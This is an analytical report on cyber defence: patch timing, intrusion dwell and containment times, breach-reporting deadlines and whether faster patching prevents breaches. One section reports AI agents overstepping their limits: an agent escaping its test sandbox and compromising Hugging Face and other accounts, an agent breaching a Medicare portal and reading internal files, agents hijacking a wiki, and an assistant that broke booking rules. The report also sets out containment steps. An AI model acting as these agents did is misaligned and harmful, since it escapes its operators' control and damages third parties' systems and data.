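The firm that patches in a week gains whether attackers exploit five or ten of the patched flaws. The firm that takes 87 days gains with five exploits but loses with ten. With ten exploits, a firm breaks even if it patches in about 58 days. That would fall to about 46 days if attackers needed only one day to build an exploit instead of ten.

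Slow firms remain at this disadvantage as long as vendors keep releasing unusually many patches that attackers can copy. In principle that period ends when AI has found most of the old flaws, but nobody can say when that will be. Stenberg expected no decrease for at least several months. Microsoft's total was lower in November than in October, but one month's drop doesn't establish a trend. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and better models find old ones that earlier tools missed, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that Atkinson describes.

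Defenders can also lose the benefit of finding a flaw first if details come out before the fix. In November a researcher published attack code for N-central, a tool that IT teams use to run networks remotely, after finding more than 30 serious vulnerabilities in it. N-able, which makes N-central, took its hosted systems offline and told customers to turn off their own servers (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*). People were soon scanning the internet for vulnerable servers, though N-able had no evidence of a successful attack.

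From January 2027, maintainers will have less time to fix high-severity and critical flaws, because Anthropic plans to allow 30 days before it publishes the details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Keeping the details private for longer might not help much, because attackers may already be able to find many of the same flaws with open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. At about 100 patches a month, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November.

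## How quickly are intrusions detected and contained?

Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. In IBM's latest annual study, organizations took an average of 183 days to identify a data breach and another 64 to contain it. Criminals often need less than an hour to spread from the first machine to a second, so even 14 days leaves them plenty of time.

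Most incidents go through entry, detection, containment and recovery, in that order. The firm can notify its regulator or customers at any point after detection. The published figures cover different parts of this sequence, and some are medians while others are means.

| Interval | Start | End | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | One group breaks in | A second group has access | 22 seconds (median) | Mandiant |
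| Breakout time | Intruder controls a first machine | Intruder reaches another machine | 29 minutes (mean) | CrowdStrike |
| Dwell time | Entry | Detection | 14 days (median) | Mandiant |
| Time to identify | Breach begins | Organisation identifies it | 183 days (mean) | IBM |
| Time to contain | Organisation identifies the breach | Organisation contains it | 64 days (mean) | IBM |

### How long intruders go unnoticed

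Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Kutscher thinks this probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Help Net Security attributes the increase largely to espionage and to North Koreans taking remote IT jobs under false identities, two kinds of case that each had a median dwell time of 122 days.

Firms seem to have become better at finding intruders themselves. They found the first evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and took about nine days to do so. When an outsider told them, the median detection time was 25 days, up from 11 the year before. The increase in detection time therefore seems to come from intrusions that the victims' own defences missed.

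A short dwell time can also mean that the attackers revealed themselves. Ransomware accounted for 13% of Mandiant's investigations. If a gang encrypts a firm's files on the fifth day and leaves a ransom note, the dwell time is five days, even though the firm's defences detected nothing. If gangs strike sooner, the median dwell time falls and detection appears to improve.

Missing logs can make the measured length of an intrusion too short. Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, but some intruders who used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. In an espionage case of median length, a firm that keeps logs for 90 days no longer has those from the first 32 days when it finds the intruder. It may never learn how the intruder got in, so it can't be sure it has closed that route. The data also leave out intrusions that nobody has found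 yet.

### What the 22 seconds mean

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell access on criminal forums, but now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in.

The 22-second figure measures only the time until the second group has access, whether or not it has done anything, so it doesn't show how quickly attackers take over a network. Only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off, up from 4% in 2022. In one case, the second group's earliest hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the first infection, and the group went on to destroy the victim's backups and deploy ransomware. The two groups can arrange a hand-off in advance, so the shorter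 time doesn't require AI.

It does change how a firm should treat a minor infection. Firms used to have eight hours to remove the first group's malware before a more dangerous group arrived. Now the second group's malware may already be on the machine, in which case a firm that removes only the first program will wrongly believe it has contained the incident. Kutscher advises firms to treat routine malware alerts as signs that a second intrusion is about to follow.

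Breakout time applies to more attacks, since most intruders need to reach other machines. The security firm CrowdStrike puts the average at 29 minutes, according to the article *IBM Data Reveals Economic Ceiling of Traditional Cybersecurity Approaches*. The article attributes this speed to attackers who use AI, which is doubtful because CrowdStrike's average covers criminal intruders in general. The article also reports a 65% reduction in a year, but CrowdStrike's figure for the previous year was 48 minutes, so the time fell by about 40%, which makes attackers about 65% faster.

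To keep such an incident to one machine, a security team has to notice it, decide what to do and isolate the machine within about half an hour. Suppose the team takes 20 minutes to examine an alert and another 25 to get permission to disconnect a server. An intruder with the average breakout time would have moved to another machine 16 minutes before the server was disconnected. Software that isolates machines automatically would be faster, but a false alarm could then cut off a payment system or a ward's patient records.

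### Why IBM's times are so much longer

IBM's 2026 study covers data breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,558 security leaders and executives at these organisations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*. The study's detection and containment times therefore rest on the accounts of about six people per organisation, whereas Mandiant's come from its own investigations. IBM included only breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, far fewer than in Equifax's breach.

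Much of the gap between Mandiant's and IBM's figures could arise because Mandiant reports a median and IBM reports a mean. If ten intrusions went unnoticed for 1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 16, 25, 60, 600 and 1,100 days, the median would be 14 days, as in Mandiant's data, and the mean would be 183, as in IBM's. The two longest cases account for 1,700 of the 1,830 total days.

The studies also cover different kinds of incident. In the financial sector, 51% of the breaches in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* were malicious attacks, and the rest came from human error or IT failures. If an employee leaves a database open to the internet, it may stay open for a year because there is no malware to trigger an alert.

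Mandiant's 14 days corresponds to IBM's 183 days to detect a breach, not to the 247-day total, which includes another 64 days to contain it. Earlier editions of IBM's study counted containment until the organisation had resolved the situation and restored service, which includes much of what other analysts call recovery. The 64 days therefore don't mean that intruders typically stay in the network for two months after someone finds them. Equifax cut off its attackers one day after noticing them, but its containment time would be much longer by IBM's earlier definition.

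The total of 247 days was up from 241 the year before, the first rise in five years according to Baker Donelson, a US law firm. Six days is a small change for a mean that a few very long cases can move, especially since the sample differs from year to year. Breaches of data held in several locations took 256 days.

Fortra, which sells security software, reports that organisations using AI and automation across their security operations contained incidents 65 days faster than those using none. The 65 days probably include time saved on identification as well as containment, because containment alone takes an average of 64 days. But an organisation that can afford AI throughout its security operations probably also has more staff and better records of its systems. Following the same organisations before and after they adopted the tools would give a better estimate of the tools' effect.

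IBM's cost figures have the same problem. Breaches that organisations dealt with in under 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes the difference almost entirely to speed. But complicated breaches take longer and cost more, so finding a breach sooner might save much less than $1.33 million.

### Finance, healthcare and the rest

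Financial firms dealt with breaches faster than average in IBM's two latest studies, and healthcare organisations were slower. The 2026 figures for finance come from *IBM's 2026 data breach report*, a blog post by Northdoor, an IT company that works with IBM.

| Sector and edition | Days to identify | Days to contain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, 2025 | 157 | 45 | 202 |
| Finance, 2026 | 165 | 55 | 220 |
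| Healthcare, 2026 | 220 | 72 | 292 |
| All sectors, 2025 | 181 | 60 | 241 |
| All sectors, 2026 | 183 | 64 | 247 |

Finance's lead over the average shrank from 39 days to 27, but this may be chance. The study covers 17 industries, so an even split would give each about 35 organisations. If one of 35 breaches took 630 days longer, the mean would rise by 18 days, which is the whole increase for finance.

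The gap of 72 days between healthcare and finance is larger and more plausible. Banks already watch transactions for fraud, which may reveal an intruder, whereas stealing a medical record may not produce an unusual transaction. Hospitals may also find containment harder because they can't disconnect a clinical system without affecting patients. The gap may also reflect differences in the kinds of breach each sector suffers, and IBM's figures don't separate these explanations.

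Official records could show how quickly some intrusions are detected and contained, but the public ones leave out the necessary dates. US hospitals and health insurers must report breaches that affect 500 or more people, and the health department publishes a list of them. The list includes the number of people affected and the date of each report, but not when the intruder got in or when the organisation contained the breach.

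European financial supervisors have better data. Under DORA, firms report when a major incident began, when they detected it and when their services recovered. DORA also requires the EU's supervisory authorities to publish a yearly summary of the number, nature, effects and costs of major incidents, but the summary doesn't have to include detection or recovery times. If the authorities added the median times for each type of firm, and separated attacks from ordinary outages, they could check IBM's survey against official reports.

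### Recovery can take months

An organisation can contain an attack in a day and still need months to recover. In IBM's 2025 study, most of the organisations that had fully recovered took more than 100 days. This excludes organisations that were still recovering, so the typical recovery time is probably longer.

Ransomware gangs now try to make recovery impossible. Help Net Security describes a case in which attackers took over the servers that managed a victim's backups, then deleted millions of backup files from cloud storage and dozens of local system backups. Disconnecting the attackers would contain such an incident but would not restore the files. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from the company's normal login system and in a form that nobody can alter.

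MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescriptions company, never fully recovered from an attack that exposed the contact and health data of about 12.9 million people. The government learned of the incident on 15 May 2024, and the company entered voluntary administration, a form of insolvency, on 3 June. The Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident* records that the government formally ended its coordination of the response on 30 September, 138 days after learning of the incident. Those 138 days cover the government's work on the consequences, not the time the company took to stop the intruder.

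Containment can last a long time if the firm has to stay disconnected. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, told operators of critical infrastructure to be ready to isolate their systems for three months (iTnews, 2026). A utility that has practised working offline can disconnect sooner because it already knows how to keep its service running.

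### Reporting deadlines

Regulated firms often have to report an incident within days or even hours. These are the main deadlines for the first report.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after learning of the incident | The firm classifies the incident as major |
| NIS2 directive | EU utilities, hospitals and other essential services | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller report | The organisation learns of a significant incident |
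| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data in the EU | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone | The organisation learns of the breach |
| US bank notification rule | US banks | 36 hours | The bank determines that a serious incident has occurred |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule of 2023 | Companies listed in the US | 4 business days | The company decides that the incident is material to investors |
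| HIPAA Breach Notification Rule | US hospitals and health insurers | 60 days at most, if 500 or more people are affected | The organisation discovers the breach |

These reporting deadlines don't measure how quickly firms contain intrusions. They run from when the firm learns of the incident, and by then an intruder may have been inside for months. A bank can also report to its supervisor within four hours and take another three weeks to remove the intruder. DORA allows for this by requiring a second report within 72 hours of the first and a final one a month after that.

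Equifax, by contrast, contained its breach quickly but announced it late. It told the public on 7 September 2017, 39 days after it took its portal offline. A public register of announcement dates would make its containment look far slower than it was.

Some rules also let the firm influence its reporting deadline. A company listed in the US has four business days to report an incident after deciding that it is material, so a slower decision postpones the deadline, though the company may not delay the decision unreasonably. Under DORA, a bank that classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours still has four hours from the classification to report it, so slow classification can also delay the report.

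### Containing an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions. It usually has passwords or access keys that let it use other systems, so containing it requires more than stopping the program.

| Step | Who can take it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's passwords, keys and open sessions | Owners of the systems it can reach | Systems that require no login |
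| Stop every running copy | Whoever runs the agent | Changes it has made and tasks it has scheduled |
| Reverse its changes | Owners of the affected systems | Sent emails, copied data and other irreversible actions |
| Restrict its permissions or return to an earlier model | Whoever runs the agent, or the model's provider | Similar behaviour that the change doesn't prevent |

Revoking credentials should usually come first, because it works even if the firm hasn't found every copy of the agent. But some systems keep accepting an access token (a temporary digital pass) until it expires, even after an administrator has disabled the account. If an agent reads five customer records a second and its token lasts another hour, it can read 18,000 more. Short-lived tokens limit this damage, as does a gateway that checks every request against current permissions.

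The firm should also save the agent's logs before it deletes anything, because it needs them to find out which systems the agent reached and what it changed. Restarting the agent with the same model, task and permissions could repeat the incident. Returning to an earlier model helps only if an update introduced the behaviour, so restricting permissions is usually safer.

Agents can't undo some of their actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The harm was small, but an agent that makes payments or cancels hospital appointments could do much more harm. A firm can require a person to approve such actions in advance, although the agent then saves less work.

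An intrusion is hardest to contain when another organisation runs the agent behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI was benchmarking the maximum cyber capability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). An agent broke out of the isolated test environment and compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that the intrusion lasted for days and OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

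The same agent had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Hugging Face could block the agent from its own network but had no control over those accounts. Only OpenAI could stop the agent everywhere, and only the four services or their users could replace the exposed credentials. OpenAI's records were therefore essential for telling the other victims what to do.

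Ordinary security failures can also lead to breaches of AI systems. SecureWorld reports that more than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study had a breach that targeted an AI model or application. Compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins caused 27% of these breaches, and badly configured cloud systems caused another 27%. In such cases the firm may need to replace exposed keys and fix the configuration, but may not need to change the model.

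### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

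| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | At most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
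| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found the incident later, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.

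OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42am to an address where the public can report security problems. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours, and initial checks began only after the weekend. Information Age reported that an earlier audit had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told parliament that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted government officials directly.

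A dwell time of 84 days would be misleading here, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent kept any access. But the vulnerability remained available to others, and for almost three months Services Australia knew of no intruder and so had no reason to fix it. The agency was working on repairs by 14 September, and the portal was offline by 25 September.

It is disputed whether the agent needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that the portal sent visitors to a guest address that required no login. The files the agent supposedly wrote to the server might have been charts that the portal created for every visitor.

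The email that emerged later makes this innocent explanation less likely. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and used it to read internal program files and create a small test file. Services Australia then confirmed that there was a vulnerability. Guest access may explain why the agent needed no password, but reading internal files goes beyond normal use of a statistics page. The agent's activity logs would show exactly what it did, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote.

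The direct harm seems to have been limited. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information, but complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI was also slow to disclose that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company confirmed that incident only after Reuters had revealed it.

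Kwon told parliament that OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately, and that it was introducing a system to intervene at once when it finds that agents can take unauthorised actions. The government plans to make reporting compulsory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalise AI companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly".

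A 72-hour deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the incident would have expired by 15 August, 26 days before the company sent its email. The deadline would not have helped OpenAI notice sooner what its agent had done. To do that, OpenAI would need to monitor its agents while they run.

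## Does faster patching prevent breaches?

Organisations that leave fewer old flaws open suffer fewer attacks, and faster patching is probably part of the reason. Its effect is hard to estimate because well-patched firms also tend to have smaller networks and better overall security. Patching also can't stop most breaches from starting, because only 31% of those in Verizon's main comparison began with a software flaw.

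### Sectors with more old flaws had more incidents

For each sector, Moody's compared the share of issuers that had a KEV at least 45 days old in February 2024 with the share that suffered at least one cyber incident over the next two years. Sectors with more old KEVs had more incidents on average. The same was true of regions, with the most incidents in Japan and Korea. But Moody's found no clear relationship between a sector's average patching speed and its incidents.

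Moody's explains that the median repair time describes the typical repair, while breaches more often come through the few serious flaws that stay open for a long time. A sector can have a short median even if many of its firms have each forgotten to patch one server.

Moody's measured the flaws before the incidents, so the incidents can't have caused the flaws. Network size is the bigger problem. A firm with many systems is more likely to have an old known exploited vulnerability (KEV), but it also has more employees to trick and more passwords to steal. Firms with old KEVs could therefore have more incidents even if the KEVs made no difference to their risk.

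| | Firms with an old KEV | Of these, attacked | Firms without one | Of these, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector with large networks | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Sector with small networks | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Both sectors | 80 | 20 (25%) | 120 | 20 (17%) |

To tell whether old KEVs are dangerous, an analyst would have to compare firms with networks of similar size. Comparing the two sectors isn't enough, even though the first has three times as many old KEVs and three times as many incidents. Comparing individual firms isn't enough either. Across both sectors, firms with an old KEV were 1.5 times as likely to suffer an attack, but only because more of them had large networks.

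Moody's incidents also include any attack in which unauthorised access led to a confirmed data breach or disrupted the business, whether it began with a stolen password or an old KEV. Sectors that must disclose breaches may appear to have more of them.

The lack of a relationship between patching speed and incidents is also weak evidence that speed doesn't matter. Software companies patch quickly but run large networks, so they could have many incidents and still have fewer than they would if they patched slowly.

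### What insurance claims show

Insurance brokers know which of their clients made a claim, so they can compare firms rather than sectors. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* matched the broker's 2018–2021 records to Bitsight's security grades for 12,000 organisations. The analysts took each organisation's grades at the start of a year and counted the attacks during that year that led to a claim or a notice to the insurer. The incident rate was 2.35% a year.

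Of Bitsight's measures, "patching cadence" correlated most strongly with incidents. The study found that 13 measures correlated significantly with incidents. On these measures, organizations with the riskiest grades had two to five times the incident rate of those with the best grade.

Patching cadence combines how quickly an organisation patches with how many of its systems have important flaws. An organisation that patches most systems in a week but neglects a few dozen could therefore get a poor grade. This may be why the grade predicts incidents but Moody's medians do not.

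The study also includes few incidents for its size. A rate of 2.35% over almost 16,000 company-years (a company-year is one organisation observed for one year) gives about 375 incidents, which the analysts divided among five grades. For some measures, the risk fell as the grade got worse, which Marsh McLennan attributes to chance.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security practice, it divided the probability of an incident at firms without the practice by the probability at firms with it.

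| Practice | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all systems ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

Most firms don't have an incident in a given year, so even a ratio of 2.19 means a small difference in absolute risk. If the overall rate were 2.35%, as in the earlier study, firms with the seven-day target for high-severity flaws would have a rate of 1.2% and the others 2.7%. Even if the target caused the whole difference, about 68 firms would have to adopt it to prevent one incident a year.

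The target probably didn't cause the whole difference. Firms reported the deadline they aimed for, not how long they took. The target for high-severity flaws also has a higher ratio than the target for critical flaws, which is strange because critical flaws are more dangerous. This is probably because a firm willing to patch even high-severity flaws within a week is unusually careful about everything else. Marsh McLennan tested each practice separately, so the ratio for patching also includes the effects of whatever else these firms do well.

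Such ratios can be misleading. In the same questionnaire, requiring a second login check for administrators' accounts had a ratio of 0.85, which would mean that it made incidents more likely. It is more plausible that the firms that required it differed from the rest in some other way, or that the result was chance. The ratio for hardening also calls for caution, because it depends on the 4% of firms that didn't do it.

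### Do other studies agree?

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 11 industry and seven university studies of which security measures work. Coalition, a cyber insurer with ties to the paper's authors, produced some of the evidence. Faster patching was consistently the second most effective measure, after reducing the number of ways into a network, for example by closing unnecessary connections.

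Coalition's customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, while those using software that its vendor no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Faster patching wouldn't help the second group, who need to replace the software.

The review also shows how much network size can matter. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in how often criminals abused their networks. Adding dozens of security measures to the calculation explained only another 3%. Similarly, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that patching was the best technical predictor of claims, but that a firm's revenue predicted them better than any technical measure.

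Few of the studies could test cause and effect. The review points out that banks are attacked often despite investing heavily in security, because criminals target them more. That targeting would make good patching look less useful than it is, while network size and general carefulness would make it look more useful. Many of the studies come from companies with products to sell, but their findings reassuringly favour routine work by a firm's own staff.

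Patching ranks lower in more recent claims data. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) lists the five practices most strongly linked to fewer claims, in order: hardening, software that detects attacks on individual machines, logging and monitoring, staff training, and incident planning. Patching isn't among them. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the same study still linked more frequent patching to better outcomes, especially when firms automated it. Ranking flaws by CVSS score alone was a weaker sign of good security.

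Patching may still be as useful as before, despite its lower rank. If most firms improve at about the same rate, patching will no longer distinguish those that suffer attacks from those that don't. Help Net Security describes this happening with the second login check, which nearly every firm now uses.

### Replaying old attacks

Testing different update schedules against the same attacks also helps separate the effect of patching from that of general carefulness. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (*Software Updates Strategies*, 2022) collected data on 352 campaigns run between 2008 and 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled and patient attack groups. They calculated how often these groups could have broken into a firm through five common Windows programs, such as Microsoft Office and Acrobat Reader, depending on how soon the firm installed each update.

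| Delay before each update | Probability that an attack succeeds | Odds compared with the best case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22–58% | 1–4.9 times |
| 1 month | 58–64% | 4.9–6.2 times |
| 3 months | 72–75% | 9.1–10.5 times |
| 7 months | 86–88% | 21.7–24.5 times |

The odds make the effect look larger than it is. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so they grow much faster than the probability as success becomes likely. Under the more favourable assumption, a one-month delay multiplied the odds by 4.9 but the probability by only 2.6.

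The figures are ranges because the records give only the month of each attack and update. The lower figure assumes that the firm updated before any attack in the same month, and the higher one assumes that the attack came first. The first month matters most for a three-day deadline, but the effect of updating within it is very uncertain. Immediate updating might have cut the probability from 58% to 22%, or hardly at all. The benefit of avoiding very long delays is clearer, because waiting seven months instead of one raised the probability by at least 23 percentage points under either assumption.

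Di Tizio and colleagues also found that firms could skip most updates. A firm that waited for a public CVE entry before updating would have installed 44 updates instead of 357. If it updated with a one-month delay, attacks on it would have succeeded 61–67% of the time, about the same as for a firm that installed every update. This supports the approach of CISA's new deadlines, which let agencies postpone less urgent fixes.

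*Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), a follow-up, goes much further, concluding that software updates "are not the answer" to improving security. It objects that updates often break other functions and that software companies use them to shift blame for bad software onto "lazy" users. These complaints are fair, but the data don't show that updates are useless. In the same dataset, a firm that waited seven months to update was much easier to break into than one that waited a month.

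The calculation has the advantage of testing every schedule against the same attackers, but it isn't a record of real breaches. It assumes that campaigns never end, which inflates the number of attacks under way at any time. It also covers only programs on employees' computers, while attackers now favour internet-facing devices such as VPN gateways.

### How much does a shorter median help?

A simple model shows how patching speed and attack speed interact. Suppose a firm closes the same fraction of its remaining flaws every day, and has closed half of them by day *m*. The share still open on day *t* is then

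S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

At Moody's all-sector median of 87 days, the firm closes about 0.8% of the remaining flaws each day, so half are left after 87 days and a quarter after 174. The table also uses Moody's 69-day median for banks and two much shorter medians for contrast.

| Median time to fix | Open on day 1 | Open on day 5 | Open on day 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days (all sectors) | 99% | 96% | 70% |
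| 69 days (banks) | 99% | 95% | 64% |
| 14 days | 95% | 78% | 11% |
| 3 days | 79% | 31% | Less than 0.01% |

If attackers start on day 44, the average time to exploit in 2025, banks still have 64% of their flaws unfixed and the typical issuer has 70%. If attackers start on day 5, neither group has had time to fix much, so the gap shrinks to one percentage point and banks' extra speed hardly matters.

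Firms would have to patch far faster to get ahead of such attacks. To close 90% of flaws before an attack on day 44, a firm needs a median patch time of about 13 days, and for an attack on day 5 it needs a median of a day and a half. With a three-day median, almost a third of the flaws would still be open on day 5.

However, attackers don't reach every firm on the first day. The model also gives the average number of days that a flaw stays open after attacks begin, counting flaws already fixed as zero:

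S(t) × m / ln 2

If attacks begin on day 5, the typical issuer is exposed for 121 days and banks for 95, which is still about 21% less. Faster patching therefore gives banks some protection against attackers who arrive late. It would give them little if AI let attackers reach every vulnerable firm within a few days.

The 70% and 64% are probably too low, because Moody's measures its median repair times from the day Bitsight first detects a flaw, while the 44 days are counted from disclosure. If Bitsight took ten days after disclosure to start detecting the flaw, only 34 days of the typical issuer's measured repair time would have passed when the attacks began, and the share still open would be 76%.

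### Why old flaws matter more than the median suggests

Patching slows down over time. In Qualys' data from inside networks, firms fixed most instances fairly quickly and then almost stopped. 35% were still open on day 28, 21% on day 91 and 9% after a year. If firms had patched at a constant rate that left 35% open on day 28, only 3% would have been open on day 91 and almost none after a year.

A mixture of two groups fits the data much better. Suppose three-quarters of instances have a median of 9 days and the other quarter a median of 250 days. The first group might be desktops that update themselves, and the second old servers that staff are reluctant to change. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the firm doubles its speed on only one group.

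| | Overall median | Open on day 7 | Open on day 28 | Open on day 91 | Open on day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys' data, 2025 | Between 7 and 28 days | 68% | 35% | 21% | 9% |
| Two-group model | 14 days | 68% | 32% | 19% | 9% |
| Quick group twice as fast | 7 days | 50% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| Slow group twice as fast | 13 days | 68% | 30% | 15% | 3% |

Speeding up the quick group halves the overall median but doesn't change the number of flaws still open after a year. Speeding up the slow group cuts that number by almost two-thirds, while barely changing the median. This is one way Moody's could be right that old flaws predict breaches and medians don't.

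A small share of neglected systems is enough to leave most firms with a way in. Suppose a firm has 20 systems, each with a 9% chance of having an open KEV. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one has an open KEV is

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85

or 85%. With a 3% chance for each system it would be 46%, and to bring it below 10% the firm would need to get each system down to about 0.5%. If the 20 systems, at 9% each, were instead always open or closed together, the chance would be only 9%. Real systems are partly independent, so the true figure for such a firm lies somewhere between 9% and 85%.

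Old flaws may be less dangerous than new ones, though. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that the chance of attackers exploiting a KEV again falls by about half after 30 days. But even if each day of exposure after day 30 counts half as much as an earlier one, the later days still make up about 60% of a year's risk in the two-group model, because there are many more of them.

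Attackers also start exploiting some flaws long after disclosure. Di Tizio and colleagues studied flaws that were first exploited after their CVE entries became public. Attackers exploited roughly 47% of these within 30 days, but took more than a year to exploit one in ten. A firm that assumes an old flaw is safe because nobody has exploited it yet will sometimes be wrong.

The best use of extra effort therefore depends on which attacks a firm expects. Faster updates for the quick group protect against attackers who strike in the first week or two, while clearing the old flaws protects against those who arrive later and search for any that are still unpatched.

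### What no patching speed can prevent

Verizon reports that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. This made exploitation the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the report's history. Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen or guessed passwords for 13%, and pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, for 6%.

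The 31% excludes breaches that came from employees' mistakes or deliberate misuse. Verizon based it on 19,905 breaches out of more than 22,000. If none of the excluded breaches involved exploitation, the share of all breaches was about 28%.

Security Point Break (2026) notes that some of the fall in password abuse came from Verizon's decision to count pretexting separately. Exploitation would still rank first if the two were combined, because together they make up only 19%.

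Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to firms falling behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. That fits the drop in the share of KEVs that organisations fully fixed. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because firms also had more KEVs to patch. The breaches all happened before the large improvements in AI systems during 2026, so the data can't show the effect of those improvements.

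Faster patching can prevent a smaller share of breaches in finance and healthcare than in retail. Exploitation of vulnerabilities accounted for only 22% of breaches in finance and 20% in healthcare, compared with 42% in retail. Exploitation's share also varied by region. It was 47% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa but 30% in North America.

Utilities may be an exception among regulated firms, because spies target them so often. Espionage was a motive in 71% of their breaches, compared with 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare. Moody's cites Verizon's previous report, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 70% of espionage cases. If both figures held for utilities, espionage through software flaws would account for about half of their breaches.

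Faster patching can't prevent every breach that begins with a software flaw, because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Attackers were already using 29% of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list by the day of disclosure. If the same share of breaches that begin with a software flaw happened before a patch was available, instant patching would prevent about 22% of all breaches, 16% of those in finance and 14% of those in healthcare. This estimate is rough because VulnCheck counts flaws rather than breaches, and a single zero-day can lead to one breach or hundreds.

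Patching also doesn't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, because the software is working as intended. Firms need other protection against this, such as a second login check.

A firm also can't patch a supplier's systems. In Verizon's data, third parties were involved in 48% of all breaches, 34% of finance breaches and 32% of healthcare breaches. The 48% overlaps with the 31%, because an attacker can enter a supplier's network through a software flaw. Some of these breaches may also involve a supplier's product that the customer could have patched itself.

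Many weaknesses at suppliers aren't software flaws, so patching doesn't fix them. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly secured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, they took almost eight months to fix half the problems. A bank that patches its own servers in three days is still exposed if a supplier with these weaknesses holds its customers' data.

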